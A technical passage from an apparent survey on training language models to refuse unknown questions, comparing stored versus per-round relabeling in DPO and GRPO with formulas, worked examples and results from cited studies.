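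Self-consistency needs a fair number of samples to track correctness well. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran a loop of this kind on math and logic problems without using reference answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the rank correlation between an answer's share of the votes and its correctness (maximum 1.0) was 0.39 with two samples per problem, 0.65 with four, 0.80 with eight and 0.89 with sixteen.

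### Preference pairs for each label

| Label | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Known | correct answer | refusal |
| Known | correct answer | wrong answer |
| Unknown | refusal | wrong answer |
| Borderline | no pair, or a pair with a low weight | |

For a known question, the first pair discourages over-refusal and the second discourages errors. The second pair requires at least one wrong answer among the model's samples. Prasad and colleagues ran into this shortage because their models became more consistent with training, and all eight answers to a problem often agreed. They then drew eight more at a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random. Refusals don't run short this way because the developer can insert a fixed refusal sentence even if the model never produced one.

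For unknown questions, some developers add a preference pair that ranks refusal above the correct answer, alongside the pair that ranks it above a wrong one. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Divide-Then-Align*, because they reasoned that rewarding unsupported correct answers encourages guessing. Their models answered with the help of retrieved text, and they treated a question as unknown if the model couldn't answer it unaided and the retrieved passages didn't contain the answer. They computed the labels once. The extra pair is riskier when questions are relabeled each round, because it directly lowers the probability of the correct answer. If the model was about to learn that answer, the next labeling is less likely to detect it.

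Sun and colleagues also noticed that DPO mostly pushed down the rejected responses and did less to improve the preferred ones. They therefore added an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response. Prasad and colleagues use a similar term, and they also multiply the whole loss by a weight for each question:

$$-w(q)\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|q)}{M_t(y_w|q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|q)}{M_t(y_l|q)}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w|q)\right]$$

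The first term is the DPO loss with $M_t$ as the reference model. In the second term, $|y_w|$ is the length of the preferred response and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the supervised loss. The weight $w(q)$ is the difference in votes between the preferred and the rejected answer, divided by $k$. If five of eight samples give the preferred answer and one gives the rejected answer, the weight is 0.5.

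The weights improved accuracy on GSM8K from 58.5% to 61.0% after one round and from 62.6% to 63.9% after two. Gains on MATH, a set of competition problems, were between 1.0 and 1.4 points. A comparable weight for refusal training would be $|2c_t(q) - 1|$, which gives a question with a correctness rate of 0.9 a weight of 0.8 and one with a rate of 0.6 a weight of 0.2. Nobody appears to have tested this weighting for refusal.

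Dropping doubtful questions is simpler, but it can leave too little data. When Prasad and colleagues kept only MATH problems whose most common answer had at least half the votes, they had about 1,800 pairs and their model reached 17.4% accuracy. Requiring 70% of the votes gave cleaner pairs but fewer than 700 of them, and accuracy fell to 14.8%, below the 15.4% from 6,700 pairs with hardly any filtering. An and colleagues also found that moderate filtering worked best when they filtered refusal data by distance from a probe's boundary.

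### One question through three rounds

The counts in this example are invented. The developer samples ten answers with each prompt and uses thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7.

| Round | Model | Ordinary prompt | Forced-answer prompt | Label | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $M_0$ | 2 right, 8 wrong | 2 right, 8 wrong | unknown | refusal over wrong answer |
| 2 | $M_1$ | 1 wrong, 9 refusals | 5 right, 5 wrong | borderline | none |
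| 3 | $M_2$ | 2 right, 8 refusals | 8 right, 2 wrong | known | correct answer over refusal, correct over wrong answer |

The starting model usually gets the question wrong, so round 1 trains it to refuse. That training also makes its most common wrong answer less likely, which could make the right answer more common by round 2. By round 3 the model can answer correctly but still refuses, and the new pairs train it to answer again. With single-pass labeling, all three rounds would have trained it to refuse.

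Some of this movement could be chance. If the true rate had stayed at 0.35 throughout, ten samples would contain two or fewer correct answers about 26% of the time, five or more about 25% of the time, and eight or more about 0.5% of the time. The label in round 3 is therefore much better evidence of a real change than the one in round 2.

### When refusals hide what the model knows

In rounds 2 and 3 of the example, the ordinary prompt gives correctness rates of 0.0 and 0.2. A developer who labeled from those outputs would mark the question unknown both times and train the model to refuse it again. A refusal shows that the model declined to answer, but not what it would have answered. Statisticians would call the resulting label censored, because the value of interest is hidden. The problem starts as soon as the first round teaches the model to refuse, and later rounds can reinforce refusals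 that earlier rounds produced.

Self-consistency fails differently, because ten identical refusals agree perfectly and a script that treats them as answers will label the question known. Worse, it will make the refusal the preferred response because it has the most votes. Leaving refusals out of the vote avoids this but may leave only one or two answers to count. Those few may not be typical, because the model may be more likely to answer when it happens to settle on a particular name or date.

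#### Forced-answer prompts

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-pass method that is a good template for step 1, although they designed it for evaluation. In the first pass, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, they ask again only the questions it refused, using a prompt that tells it to always answer and includes ten example questions with answers. Together, the two passes show which questions the model refused and which it would have gotten wrong.

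From these counts they estimate a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a question's probability of being refused and its probability of getting a wrong answer. A single answer per question doesn't reveal either probability. They therefore model refusals and errors as two correlated normal variables, each with a cutoff, and find the correlation $\rho$ that best fits the counts. The index is then

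$$\rho_S = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right)$$

On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the model refuses 50 and would get 50 of the 100 wrong if forced to answer every question. If refusals were unrelated to errors, about 25 of the wrong answers would fall among the refused questions, and the index would be zero. If 40 of the wrong answers fall there, $\rho$ is about 0.81 and the index about 0.80.

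Pan and colleagues used four first-pass prompts to make models more or less willing to refuse. They then compared how much different scores changed across the prompts on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. Across the five models compared, the standard deviation averaged 39% of the mean for the refusal rate and 9% for the Refusal Index. A developer could therefore run both passes after every round to see whether the model is getting better at choosing which questions to refuse or just refusing more, although the index needs a large test set to be stable.

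To use the second pass for labeling, the developer needs $k$ forced answers per question, whereas Pan and colleagues collected one. The developer should also use the same forced-answer prompt for every question, including those the model answered willingly. Otherwise the correctness rates of answered and refused questions come from different prompts, and some of the difference between them may be due to the wording.

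A model may also refuse despite the instruction. Pan and colleagues count these refusals as wrong answers, which does little harm in their tests because most of their models rarely refused in the second pass. Such refusals could become common after several rounds of refusal training, and counting them as wrong would then bring back the censoring. It is safer to leave the refused questions unlabeled and track whether their number grows from round to round.

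Some evidence suggests that training can override a prompt. Sun and colleagues tested models that other groups had fine-tuned to answer even when the retrieved text was unhelpful. These models kept answering even when explicitly told to say "I don't know", and two of them never refused a test question. Refusal training could make a model's tendency to refuse just as hard to override with a prompt.

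#### Blocking refusals and using another copy

A developer can also suppress refusals during sampling. If the model always refuses with the same sentence, the sampling software can block the opening words of that sentence, or start each response with words like "The answer is". Neither method requires the model to follow an instruction. But the model may still refuse in other words, and forced answers may be less accurate than its usual ones. Nobody appears to have tested this as a source of labels.

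Another option is to question a copy of the model that has had similar training without refusals. *BAPO* (2026) does this to check a model that searches for information in several steps and then answers or refuses. The comparison model was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. On the problems the refusing model declined, the comparison model failed 74.7% of the time at the smallest size (3 billion parameters) and 76.7% at the two larger sizes. Judging the refusals also requires the comparison model's failure rate on all problems, because refusing at random would give about that rate.

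*BAPO* used the twin only for evaluation. Using a twin to produce labels requires a second training run, and its knowledge may diverge from that of the model being trained. The starting model can serve as a copy without extra training, but its labels are just single-pass labels. Switching off an adapter has the same problem, because it restores the starting model with its original gaps in knowledge. A forced-answer prompt is therefore the best default, because it measures the current model, and a twin can serve as an occasional check.

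### Starting points and old data

Each new round can continue from the last model or restart from the first. Prasad and colleagues use $M_1$ as the starting point for $M_2$. Wang, Li and Lu (2024), in *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, restart from the original base model to avoid overfitting. In each of their three rounds, they run DPO on correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, use the resulting model to write new solutions, and keep those with the right final answer. They then fine-tune the base model on the enlarged collection.

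The larger model, Flan-T5-Large, scored 30.8% on GSM8K after ordinary fine-tuning, 35.6% after self-training without DPO, and 37.4% after self-training with DPO. Both kinds of self-training restarted from the base model, so the comparison doesn't show whether restarting helped.

When refusal training restarts from $M_0$, the labels may not fit the model because they describe $M_t$. If the model learned an answer in round 2, the label "known" is right for $M_2$ but wrong for $M_0$, so $M_0$ would be trained on an answer it doesn't know. Such mismatches may increase over-refusal, as Cheng and colleagues' experiment with borrowed labels suggested. Continuing from the last model keeps the labels matched to the model, but it also carries over any tendency to refuse too often.

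The choice of DPO reference model affects how strongly a round can undo that habit. The push that DPO gives a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. Here $m$ is $\beta$ times the preferred response's gain in log-probability over the rejected one since the reference model. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and that earlier rounds raised the log-probability of refusing a question by 20 relative to answering it. With these invented numbers, a new round begins with the following values of $\sigma(-m)$:

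| New label | Reference reset to the latest model | Reference kept at $M_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| still unknown (refusal over wrong answer) | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| now known (correct answer over refusal) | 0.50 | 0.88 |

With the original reference, the loss gives less weight to pairs the model has already learned and the most weight to pairs whose label has reversed. With a fresh reference, it weights both kinds of pair equally at the start of the round, so a question that stays unknown gets another full push toward refusal every round. This favors keeping the original reference when the aim is to correct stale labels. Prasad and colleagues reset the reference each round, but their training had no refusals to reverse. Some preference methods, such as ORPO, avoid the choice because they use no reference model. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* tests ORPO alongside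 DPO.

A developer also has to decide which questions to relabel. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (2025) presents a text classification method that relabels the whole dataset in every round with the newly trained classifier. In refusal training, the labels of borderline questions change most easily, but rechecking only those would miss questions the model used to answer every time and has since forgotten, as well as questions that were firmly unknown but that it can now answer.

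The results on MATH suggest that the borders can move far in one round. The number of original problems that yielded a usable pair rose from about 600 in the first round to 1,200 in the second, even though Prasad and colleagues had raised the required share of votes from 50% to 60%. If relabeling every question is impractical, a reasonable compromise is to relabel the borderline questions and a random sample of the others. If more labels in that sample have changed than chance would explain, the rest need checking too.

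Wang and colleagues can safely add new solutions to old ones, because a correct solution to a math problem stays correct. In refusal training, a preference pair that ranks a correct answer above a wrong one also stays valid. Only pairs that involve a refusal can become invalid, because whether the model should refuse depends on what it currently knows. A developer can reuse the stored answers and rebuild these pairs from the latest labels. Even valid old pairs may become less useful for training over time, because they contain responses that the current model would rarely give.

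### What the iterative studies renewed

A pipeline can generate new responses in every round without rechecking which questions the model knows. Three studies that appear to relabel questions differ in whether they recheck this.

Piché, Milios and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection*, trained models to write short biographies and accounts of historical events, and to refuse when they knew too little. Their method, ReSearch, runs all its iterations before training, so the model's weights don't change between them. The model writes 16 drafts and rates how well each claim agrees with the other drafts. It then writes 16 more with the most likely claims in its prompt. The main experiments used three iterations.

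ReSearch then adds a refusal to the drafts and ranks everything by expected utility:

$$U = n_{\text{true}} - \lambda\, n_{\text{false}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\rho^*}{1-\rho^*}$$

Here $n_{\text{true}}$ and $n_{\text{false}}$ are the expected numbers of true and false claims, and $\rho^*$ is a target accuracy set by the developer. A refusal has a utility of zero. A draft with six true and four false claims scores 2 if the target is 50%, so it ranks above a refusal. If the target is 80%, each false claim subtracts four points, so the draft scores −10 and ranks below a refusal. For DPO, Piché and colleagues pair the two best responses with the two worst, so the same refusal sentence can be preferred for one topic and rejected for another.

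On biographies, with Llama 2 7B and a target of 50%, the results after one training run were:

| Model | True claims | Claims per topic | Refusals | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 13.5 | 1% | −1.14 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90% | 3.9 | 73% | 3.12 |
| DPO | 86% | 6.1 | 52% | 4.65 |

DPO gave a better balance than supervised fine-tuning, with fewer refusals and more claims. But when Piché and colleagues asked the Llama models about invented historical events, the DPO model seldom refused, while the supervised fine-tuned model always did. ReSearch shows that pairs built from a model's own self-consistency can teach refusal. However, it scores the drafts with one fixed model and trains only once, so it doesn't relabel questions or report results for later training rounds.

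Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, trained a model in three rounds, using supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO. They define an unknown question as one with no definite answer for anyone, because it is incomplete, ambiguous, about the future or based on a false assumption. The model rewrites ordinary questions into these forms, explains why each can't be answered, and scores how far the result differs from the original question and answer. Pairs with high scores become training data, and the updated model repeats the process.

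Deng and colleagues generate new questions and explanations in every round and apply a new quality filter, but they don't relabel questions as the model's knowledge changes. They label a question "unknown" because of how the model rewrote it, and never check whether the model could answer it. This makes sense for their purpose, since a question with a false assumption doesn't become answerable when the model learns more.

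GPT-4 compared responses from the third-round model with those from earlier rounds. The table gives the share of comparisons that the third-round model won on two test sets, QnotA and KUQP.

| Base model and test set | Against round 1 | Against round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, QnotA | 62.5% | 52.2% |
| Vicuna, KUQP | 52.8% | 57.8% |
| LLaMA-2, QnotA | 54.4% | 51.3% |
| LLaMA-2, KUQP | 53.4% | 50.6% |

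Each test set has 320 questions, so a win rate between about 45% and 55% is hard to distinguish from an even split. Only two of the eight figures are clearly outside that range. Deng and colleagues stopped after the third round because performance was no longer improving significantly and the filter was rejecting more than half of the new data. They suggest that using the same original questions in every round limited further progress.

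The self-consistency loop of Prasad and colleagues comes closest to relabeling. It samples new answers and counts the votes again in every round, although it has no refusals and no known/unknown labels. It leaves out problems without a clear majority, but these can enter training in the next round. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3 8B, first with a single answer per problem and then with the majority answer from eight samples.

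| Training rounds | GSM8K, single | GSM8K, majority | MATH, single | MATH, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.0% | 71.5% | 17.4% | 25.7% |
| 2 | 63.9% | 71.1% | 19.7% | 24.6% |
| 3 | 64.2% | 70.8% | 19.8% | 24.7% |

The starting model's single answers were right 41.2% of the time on GSM8K and 14.5% on MATH, so most of the gain on GSM8K came in the first round. The third round added almost nothing on either set. Majority accuracy stopped rising after the first round, which suggests that later rounds mainly taught the model to give its own majority answer more reliably. In refusal training, a change like this would move questions from borderline to known without the model learning new facts. With Llama-3.1 8B, however, majority accuracy rose another 2 to 3 points in the second round.

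Labels from self-consistency did nearly as well as labels from reference answers. The same kind of loop with reference answers reached 64.3% on GSM8K and 20.3% on MATH after two rounds. Self-consistency may work better on math than on factual questions, though, because wrong math solutions tend to produce many different numbers. Tan and colleagues showed that models often repeat the same wrong answer to factual questions.

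The share of votes for the most common answer also rose with every round, partly because the models became more accurate and partly, Prasad and colleagues suspect, because preference training makes outputs less varied. They raised the required share from 50% to 70% on GSM8K for the second round. In a refusal loop, a fixed self-consistency threshold would label more questions "known" each round even if the model were no more accurate. Checking a few hundred questions against reference answers after each round would show whether the model still answers questions above the threshold correctly as often as before.

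### Old labels against new ones

A brief search found no experiment that compares single-pass labels with per-round labels for refusal while holding the data and computing power fixed. The round-by-round scores above don't isolate the effect of relabeling. In the self-consistency study, for example, the second-round model had new votes, but also more training and a different set of problems. The study didn't run a second round with the old votes, which would have shown how much of the gain occurs without new ones.

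*LoopTool* (2025), which trains models to call software tools, has the most direct comparison of fixed and renewed data. Performance leveled off by the second iteration and fell after the third when the data stayed fixed, but kept rising when the data was renewed. The renewed data also included newly written difficult cases and corrections to faulty reference answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of measuring the model again. *LoopTool* also reports that accuracy fell significantly without the step that checks the reference answers, which suggests that correcting errors accounted for part of the benefit.

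Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Iterative Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, choose preference pairs according to whether the current model has learned a problem well, learned it wrongly or not learned it. These categories are similar to known/unknown labels that change with the model. They report an overall improvement of 3.6% over standard DPO on reasoning tasks. But their method also adjusts training to the model's confidence, so the gain can't be credited to the updated categories alone.

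Fu and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how models judge their own knowledge. Their retrained judgment adapter clearly outperformed a frozen one, but only after they had deliberately taught the model new facts.

A fair test would need at least three versions of the same training run. One would keep the original labels and responses, another would keep the labels but sample new responses each round, and a third would relabel the questions and sample new responses each round. The difference in results between the last two would be the effect of relabeling.

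An equal-compute comparison also gives the single-pass version the same total number of samples. Relabeling a question over three rounds with ten samples each takes 30 samples, and the single-pass version could draw all 30 at the start. For a question with a true correctness rate of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5, using 30 samples instead of ten cuts the chance of a wrong label from 37% to about 18%. Relabeling is better only if the benefit of fresh labels outweighs the loss of precision in each one.

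*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sorts its test questions by whether the initial model answered them correctly, a practice that Zhu and colleagues criticize. Sorting them that way in this comparison would favor the version trained on the old labels, so the questions would need to be sorted separately for each final model, using the answers it gives when it is not allowed to abstain.

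## Relabeling at every training step, and intervals in between

Labels kept for a whole round are already out of date by the second training step, because the model has changed since they were made. GRPO avoids this by sampling new answers to a question just before each update and using their rewards in place of a known/unknown label.

### How a group of answers acts as a label

Take the ternary reward in *TruthRL* (+1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal, −1 for a wrong one). GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly the update encourages or discourages a response. Suppose the model responds to the same question eight times early in training and eight times later on:

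| Group | Right | Wrong | Refusals | Mean reward | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a refusal | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 5 | 2 | −0.5 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Later | 5 | 1 | 2 | +0.5 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

The standard deviation is 0.71 in both groups. In the early group, a refusal earns a reward of 0 and the mean is −0.5, so its advantage is 0.5/0.71, or +0.71. In the later group, the refusal still earns 0 but the mean is +0.5, so its advantage is −0.71. The update therefore encourages refusal in the early group and discourages it in the later one, without any stored label.

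For a group of $G$ responses with $n_c$ right answers, $n_w$ wrong ones and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the advantage of a refusal is

$$A_{\text{refusal}} = \frac{n_w - n_c}{G\,\sigma}$$

Its sign depends only on whether wrong answers outnumber right ones. *TruthRL* instead counts every group with a refusal and at least one correct answer as discouraging refusal, but the early group above is a counterexample.

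Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, express the same rule as a threshold. If the model is right with probability $p$ when it attempts an answer, the expected reward for attempting is $2p - 1$. That is less than the 0 for refusing whenever $p$ is below 0.5. A developer can move this threshold by changing the reward for refusal, $r_a$, because refusing then pays better whenever $p$ is below $(1 + r_a)/2$. *TruthRL* reports three settings for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that the model answered with the help of retrieved web pages:

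| Reward for refusal | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The paper concludes that the best reward for a refusal is 0. But its main score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, equals the average reward when a refusal earns 0. The other two settings train the model to maximize something other than this score.

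Relabeling at every step renews only the labels of the questions in that step's batch. Pan and colleagues trained for 20 steps with 64 questions per step on a set of 656 questions, so the model trained on each question about twice.

### Stored labels against implicit ones

The main experiments in *TruthRL* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG and tested them on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. Without retrieved text, which is the setting closest to ordinary refusal training, the averages over the four sets were:

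| Model and method | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% |
| Llama, ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% |
| Qwen, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| Qwen, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| Qwen, ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% |

The ternary reward did much better than R-Tuning, which used stored labels. This doesn't show that fresh labels are better, because the two methods also differ in other ways. R-Tuning is supervised fine-tuning, and the developers labeled a question unknown only if all 256 answers sampled from the starting model were wrong. A question that the model gets right one time in ten therefore counts as known under R-Tuning, while the ternary reward pushes the model to refuse it.

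Tests on the math problems in GSM8K have a similar weakness. After training on CRAG, the R-Tuning model refused 91.3% of the problems and answered 2.4% correctly, while the model trained with the ternary reward refused 2.7% and answered 84.6% correctly. Much of the R-Tuning model's drop in accuracy probably came from supervised fine-tuning itself rather than from over-refusal caused by stored labels, because ordinary supervised fine-tuning with no refusals also cut accuracy, from 83.0% to 16.3%.

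A "knowledge-enhanced" variant, which adds the stored labels to the same reinforcement learning, provides a better comparison. If a question is labeled unknown, a refusal gets +1 and every other response gets −1, even a correct answer. All other questions keep the ternary reward. The labels come from the same 256 samples, taken once before training, and the paper calls this measurement static. The variant therefore allows a comparison of stored and implicit labels with the model, data and algorithm held fixed.

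| Llama, with retrieved text | Score on CRAG | Average score | Average share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary reward | 37.2 | 25.6 | 18.8% |
| Ternary reward and stored labels | 32.7 | 23.2 | 18.9% |
| Binary reward | 20.8 | 4.5 | 47.7% |
| Binary reward and stored labels | 27.4 | 11.7 | 38.3% |

With the ternary reward, the stored labels lowered the score on all four test sets, almost entirely because the share of correct answers fell by about 2.3 points on average. The average share of wrong answers hardly changed. With a binary reward, which treats a refusal as an error, the stored labels helped because they provided the only incentive to refuse.

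The paper attributes the loss to labels that became outdated as the model changed, and the arithmetic of GRPO supports this. In a group that contains only refusals and wrong answers, the rewards take two values, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the distance between them. The advantages are therefore the same whether a refusal earns 0 or +1. The stored label changes the update only when the group contains a correct answer, which is exactly when the unknown label is in doubt. If the early group above had been labeled unknown, its one correct answer would have had an advantage of −0.58 instead of +2.12.

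Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses rather than newly learned facts. The paper also doesn't report repeated runs or a version that recomputes the labels during training. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that stale labels reduce the number of correct answers a model gives. The loss might be larger with a looser definition of "unknown", because a smaller improvement in the model would make the label wrong.

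### Computing an explicit label from each group

Some methods use the current group of sampled responses to label the question explicitly, then set the rewards by that label. *REIN* (2026) samples 16 responses and treats the question as within the model's knowledge if at least one is correct. A refusal earns −1 in that case and +1 if none is correct. *KARL* also uses the sampled responses to estimate whether the model can solve the question. For a solvable question, a refusal earns −1, the same as a wrong answer.

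These labels are always current, but the threshold matters as much as it does with stored labels. *REIN* counts a question as known if any of 16 tries is correct, so a question that the model gets right one time in ten has an 81% chance of counting as known. When it does, this part of the reward gives a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1, which favors guessing even though the guess is wrong nine times in ten. A developer who wants a cautious model would need to require more than one correct answer.

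Pan and colleagues avoid a yes-or-no label and make the value of a refusal depend on the group's success rate. They compute

$$\hat{p} = \frac{n_c}{n_c + n_w}$$

from the attempted answers only, and argue that the right reward for refusing is $1 - 2\hat{p}$. This is the expected loss that a refusal avoids minus the expected gain that it gives up. It runs from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds.

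Putting this value directly into the reward has a side effect they call the coupling problem. On a hard question, the higher reward for refusals raises the group's mean, which reduces the advantage of the rare correct answers. In the early group above, a refusal would get a reward of 0.67 instead of 0, and the advantage of the one correct answer would fall from 2.12 to 1.54. In their test, this version lowered average accuracy from 67.07% to 66.31%.

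TIAR therefore computes the ordinary ternary advantages and then adds $\lambda(1 - 2\hat{p})$ to those of refusals only, with $\lambda$ normally set to 1. The advantage of a refusal rises from 0.71 to 1.37 in the early group and falls from −0.71 to −1.37 in the later group. The adjustment always has the same sign as the ternary advantage, so it increases its magnitude and leaves the threshold at 0.5.

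TIAR's gains were small. Pan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should often decline because they are ambiguous, out of date or based on a false assumption. They measured refusal by F1, which combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. TIAR beat the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and its average accuracy was 72.6%, against 72.7% for the ternary reward.

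Among the five methods compared, TIAR had the best or tied for the best F1 in two of six categories with Llama and three of six with Qwen3-8B, fewer than the five of six claimed in the abstract. Each result comes from a single run, and the effect of $\lambda$ was erratic. On one set of time-sensitive questions, accuracy was 54% with $\lambda$ at 0, 37% at 0.3 and 55% at 1. Differences between runs could easily be larger than TIAR's gains.

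### A threshold that rises during training

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, also remeasure the model at each step, but they raise the standard it has to meet as training goes on. They trained models on math problems and logic puzzles, about half of which have no solution. The model can solve a problem, declare it unsolvable or say that it is beyond its capabilities. Only the last response is a refusal in the sense used here, and it earns

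$$R_{\text{refusal}} = \lambda(\tau - \beta)$$

where $\beta$ is the share of correct responses in the current group of 12 and $\tau$ is a target accuracy. A refusal earns a positive reward while the group's accuracy is below the target and a negative one once it is above.

They argue that with a fixed target $\tau$, the model will eventually stop refusing and guess on hard problems. For a solvable problem, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the expected reward for answering is never negative. If $\tau$ stays at 0.4 and the model's accuracy rises to 0.6, a refusal earns $-0.2\lambda$, which is always worse than answering. To prevent this, they raise $\tau$ steadily from 0.4 to 1.0 over 400 steps.

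This argument holds for a problem that the model now solves 60% of the time, but not for harder ones. Because $\beta$ is specific to each problem's group, a refusal still gets a positive reward on any problem where accuracy remains below 0.4. With a fixed threshold, a developer would expect fewer refusals as the model improves. Raising $\tau$ mostly requires the model to be more reliable before it answers. With $\lambda$ at 1, refusing is rewarded more than answering when the model's success rate is below about $\tau/2$, so the schedule moves the effective threshold from 0.2 to 0.5, the level built into the ternary reward.

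Because $\beta$ counts refusals as responses that aren't correct, it has the same censoring problem as labels taken from ordinary prompts. If the model refuses nine times out of 12 and answers correctly the other three, $\beta$ is 0.25. With a target of 0.4, a refusal then receives a positive reward even though the model has made no errors. Correct answers still receive more, which limits the damage. Using only the attempted answers, as TIAR does, would avoid the problem.

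Peng and colleagues compared the rising target with one fixed at 0.4 on Qwen3-4B:

| Test problems | Fixed: correct | Fixed: refused | Rising: correct | Rising: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven sets, average | 78.4% | 4.36% | 78.6% | 6.87% |
| Hamiltonian cycle puzzles | 69.6% | 18.49% | 67.8% | 26.82% |
| Hamiltonian path puzzles | 83.3% | 12.00% | 75.8% | 19.00% |
| AIME competition math | 55.5% | 0% | 55.0% | 0% |

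The rising target produced somewhat more refusals, but they weren't consistently better chosen. Nearly all the refusals under both schedules were on the Hamiltonian puzzles, which require a route that visits every point of a network once. On the cycle puzzles, the extra refusals mostly replaced errors, but on the path puzzles they replaced correct answers, and the share of errors didn't fall. Neither model refused any AIME problems, though both got about 30% of the solvable ones wrong.

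The comparison also can't show that changing $\tau$ during training matters in itself. The final models trained for 320 steps, by which time the stated schedule would have brought $\tau$ to 0.88. A run with $\tau$ fixed at 0.88 might have refused just as often. In 40-step runs with fixed values, raising $\tau$ from 0.4 to 1.0 increased refusals from 9.2% to 16.3% and reduced correct responses from 61.4% to 58.9%. The main comparison used one run per schedule. The paper's main text describes the schedule differently, as following a moving average of the model's confidence on solvable problems.

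A rising target could still be useful early in training, when a strict threshold might lead the model into the "abstention trap" described in *KARL*. That method addresses the trap by training in two stages. The model first explores what it can answer, then learns when to refuse.

### Updating every few steps

Questions can also be relabeled at intervals between once per round and once per step. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested several such intervals with DPO. One copy of the model generated responses while another trained on them, and the trained weights were copied to the generating model every $s$ training steps. With $s = 1$, every response came from the current model, and with no copying, every response came from the starting model, as in ordinary DPO.

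They tested mathematics and general instruction following, not refusal. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and a correct answer was preferred to a wrong one. For instructions, another model scored the responses, and the best was preferred to the worst. In the results below, GPT-4o judged the quality of responses to two further sets of test prompts, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. All runs began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

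| Weights copied | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | | |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | | | | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Every step, GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

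In mathematics, copying the weights every 10 or 100 steps worked about as well as copying them every step, with differences within the margin of error. On instructions, most of the gain also came from updating the weights at all, rather than from updating them more often. The low Arena-Hard score at an interval of 10 may be due to the choice of judge, because all three intervals scored between 59.4 and 60.7 with an earlier version of GPT-4.

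An interval of 100 steps covered very different shares of the data in the two tasks. The math runs drew on about 260,000 problems, 64 at a time, so 100 steps covered less than 3% of them. The instruction runs used only 1,000 prompts and went through all of them in 32 steps, so 100 steps was about three passes. Lanchantin and colleagues found an interval of 100 too unstable for the instruction task with the settings they used. Refusal datasets are often small too. With the 656 questions that Pan and colleagues used, 100 steps of 64 questions would be almost ten passes. Developers should therefore count the interval in passes through the data as well as in steps.

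Refusal training may also be more sensitive to the interval than mathematics, because a preferred refusal can go stale and a correct solution can't.

Keeping the original model as the DPO reference would help a new round reverse old refusals, but in the math experiments, a fixed reference increased the risk that responses would become very short and less accurate. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore updated the reference together with the generating model in that task. "I don't know" is also very short, so a developer who keeps the original reference in refusal training should watch for a similar collapse toward very short responses.

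*TruthRL* comes closest to comparing relabeling intervals for refusal itself. It compared a single round of DPO, repeated rounds with fresh preference pairs, and GRPO. The scores are for Llama with retrieved text, averaged over the same four question sets.

| Method | Score | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO once | −10.1 | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% |
| First repetition | −4.4 | 44.3% | 48.7% | 7.0% |
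| Second repetition | −0.1 | 45.6% | 45.7% | 8.7% |
| Third repetition | 12.6 | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Fourth repetition | −2.0 | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
| GRPO, ternary reward | 25.6 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Repeating DPO raised the score by nearly 23 points, but the score fell in the fourth repetition. GRPO answered almost the same share of questions correctly as the third repetition of DPO, so its higher score came from refusing more of the questions it would otherwise have gotten wrong.

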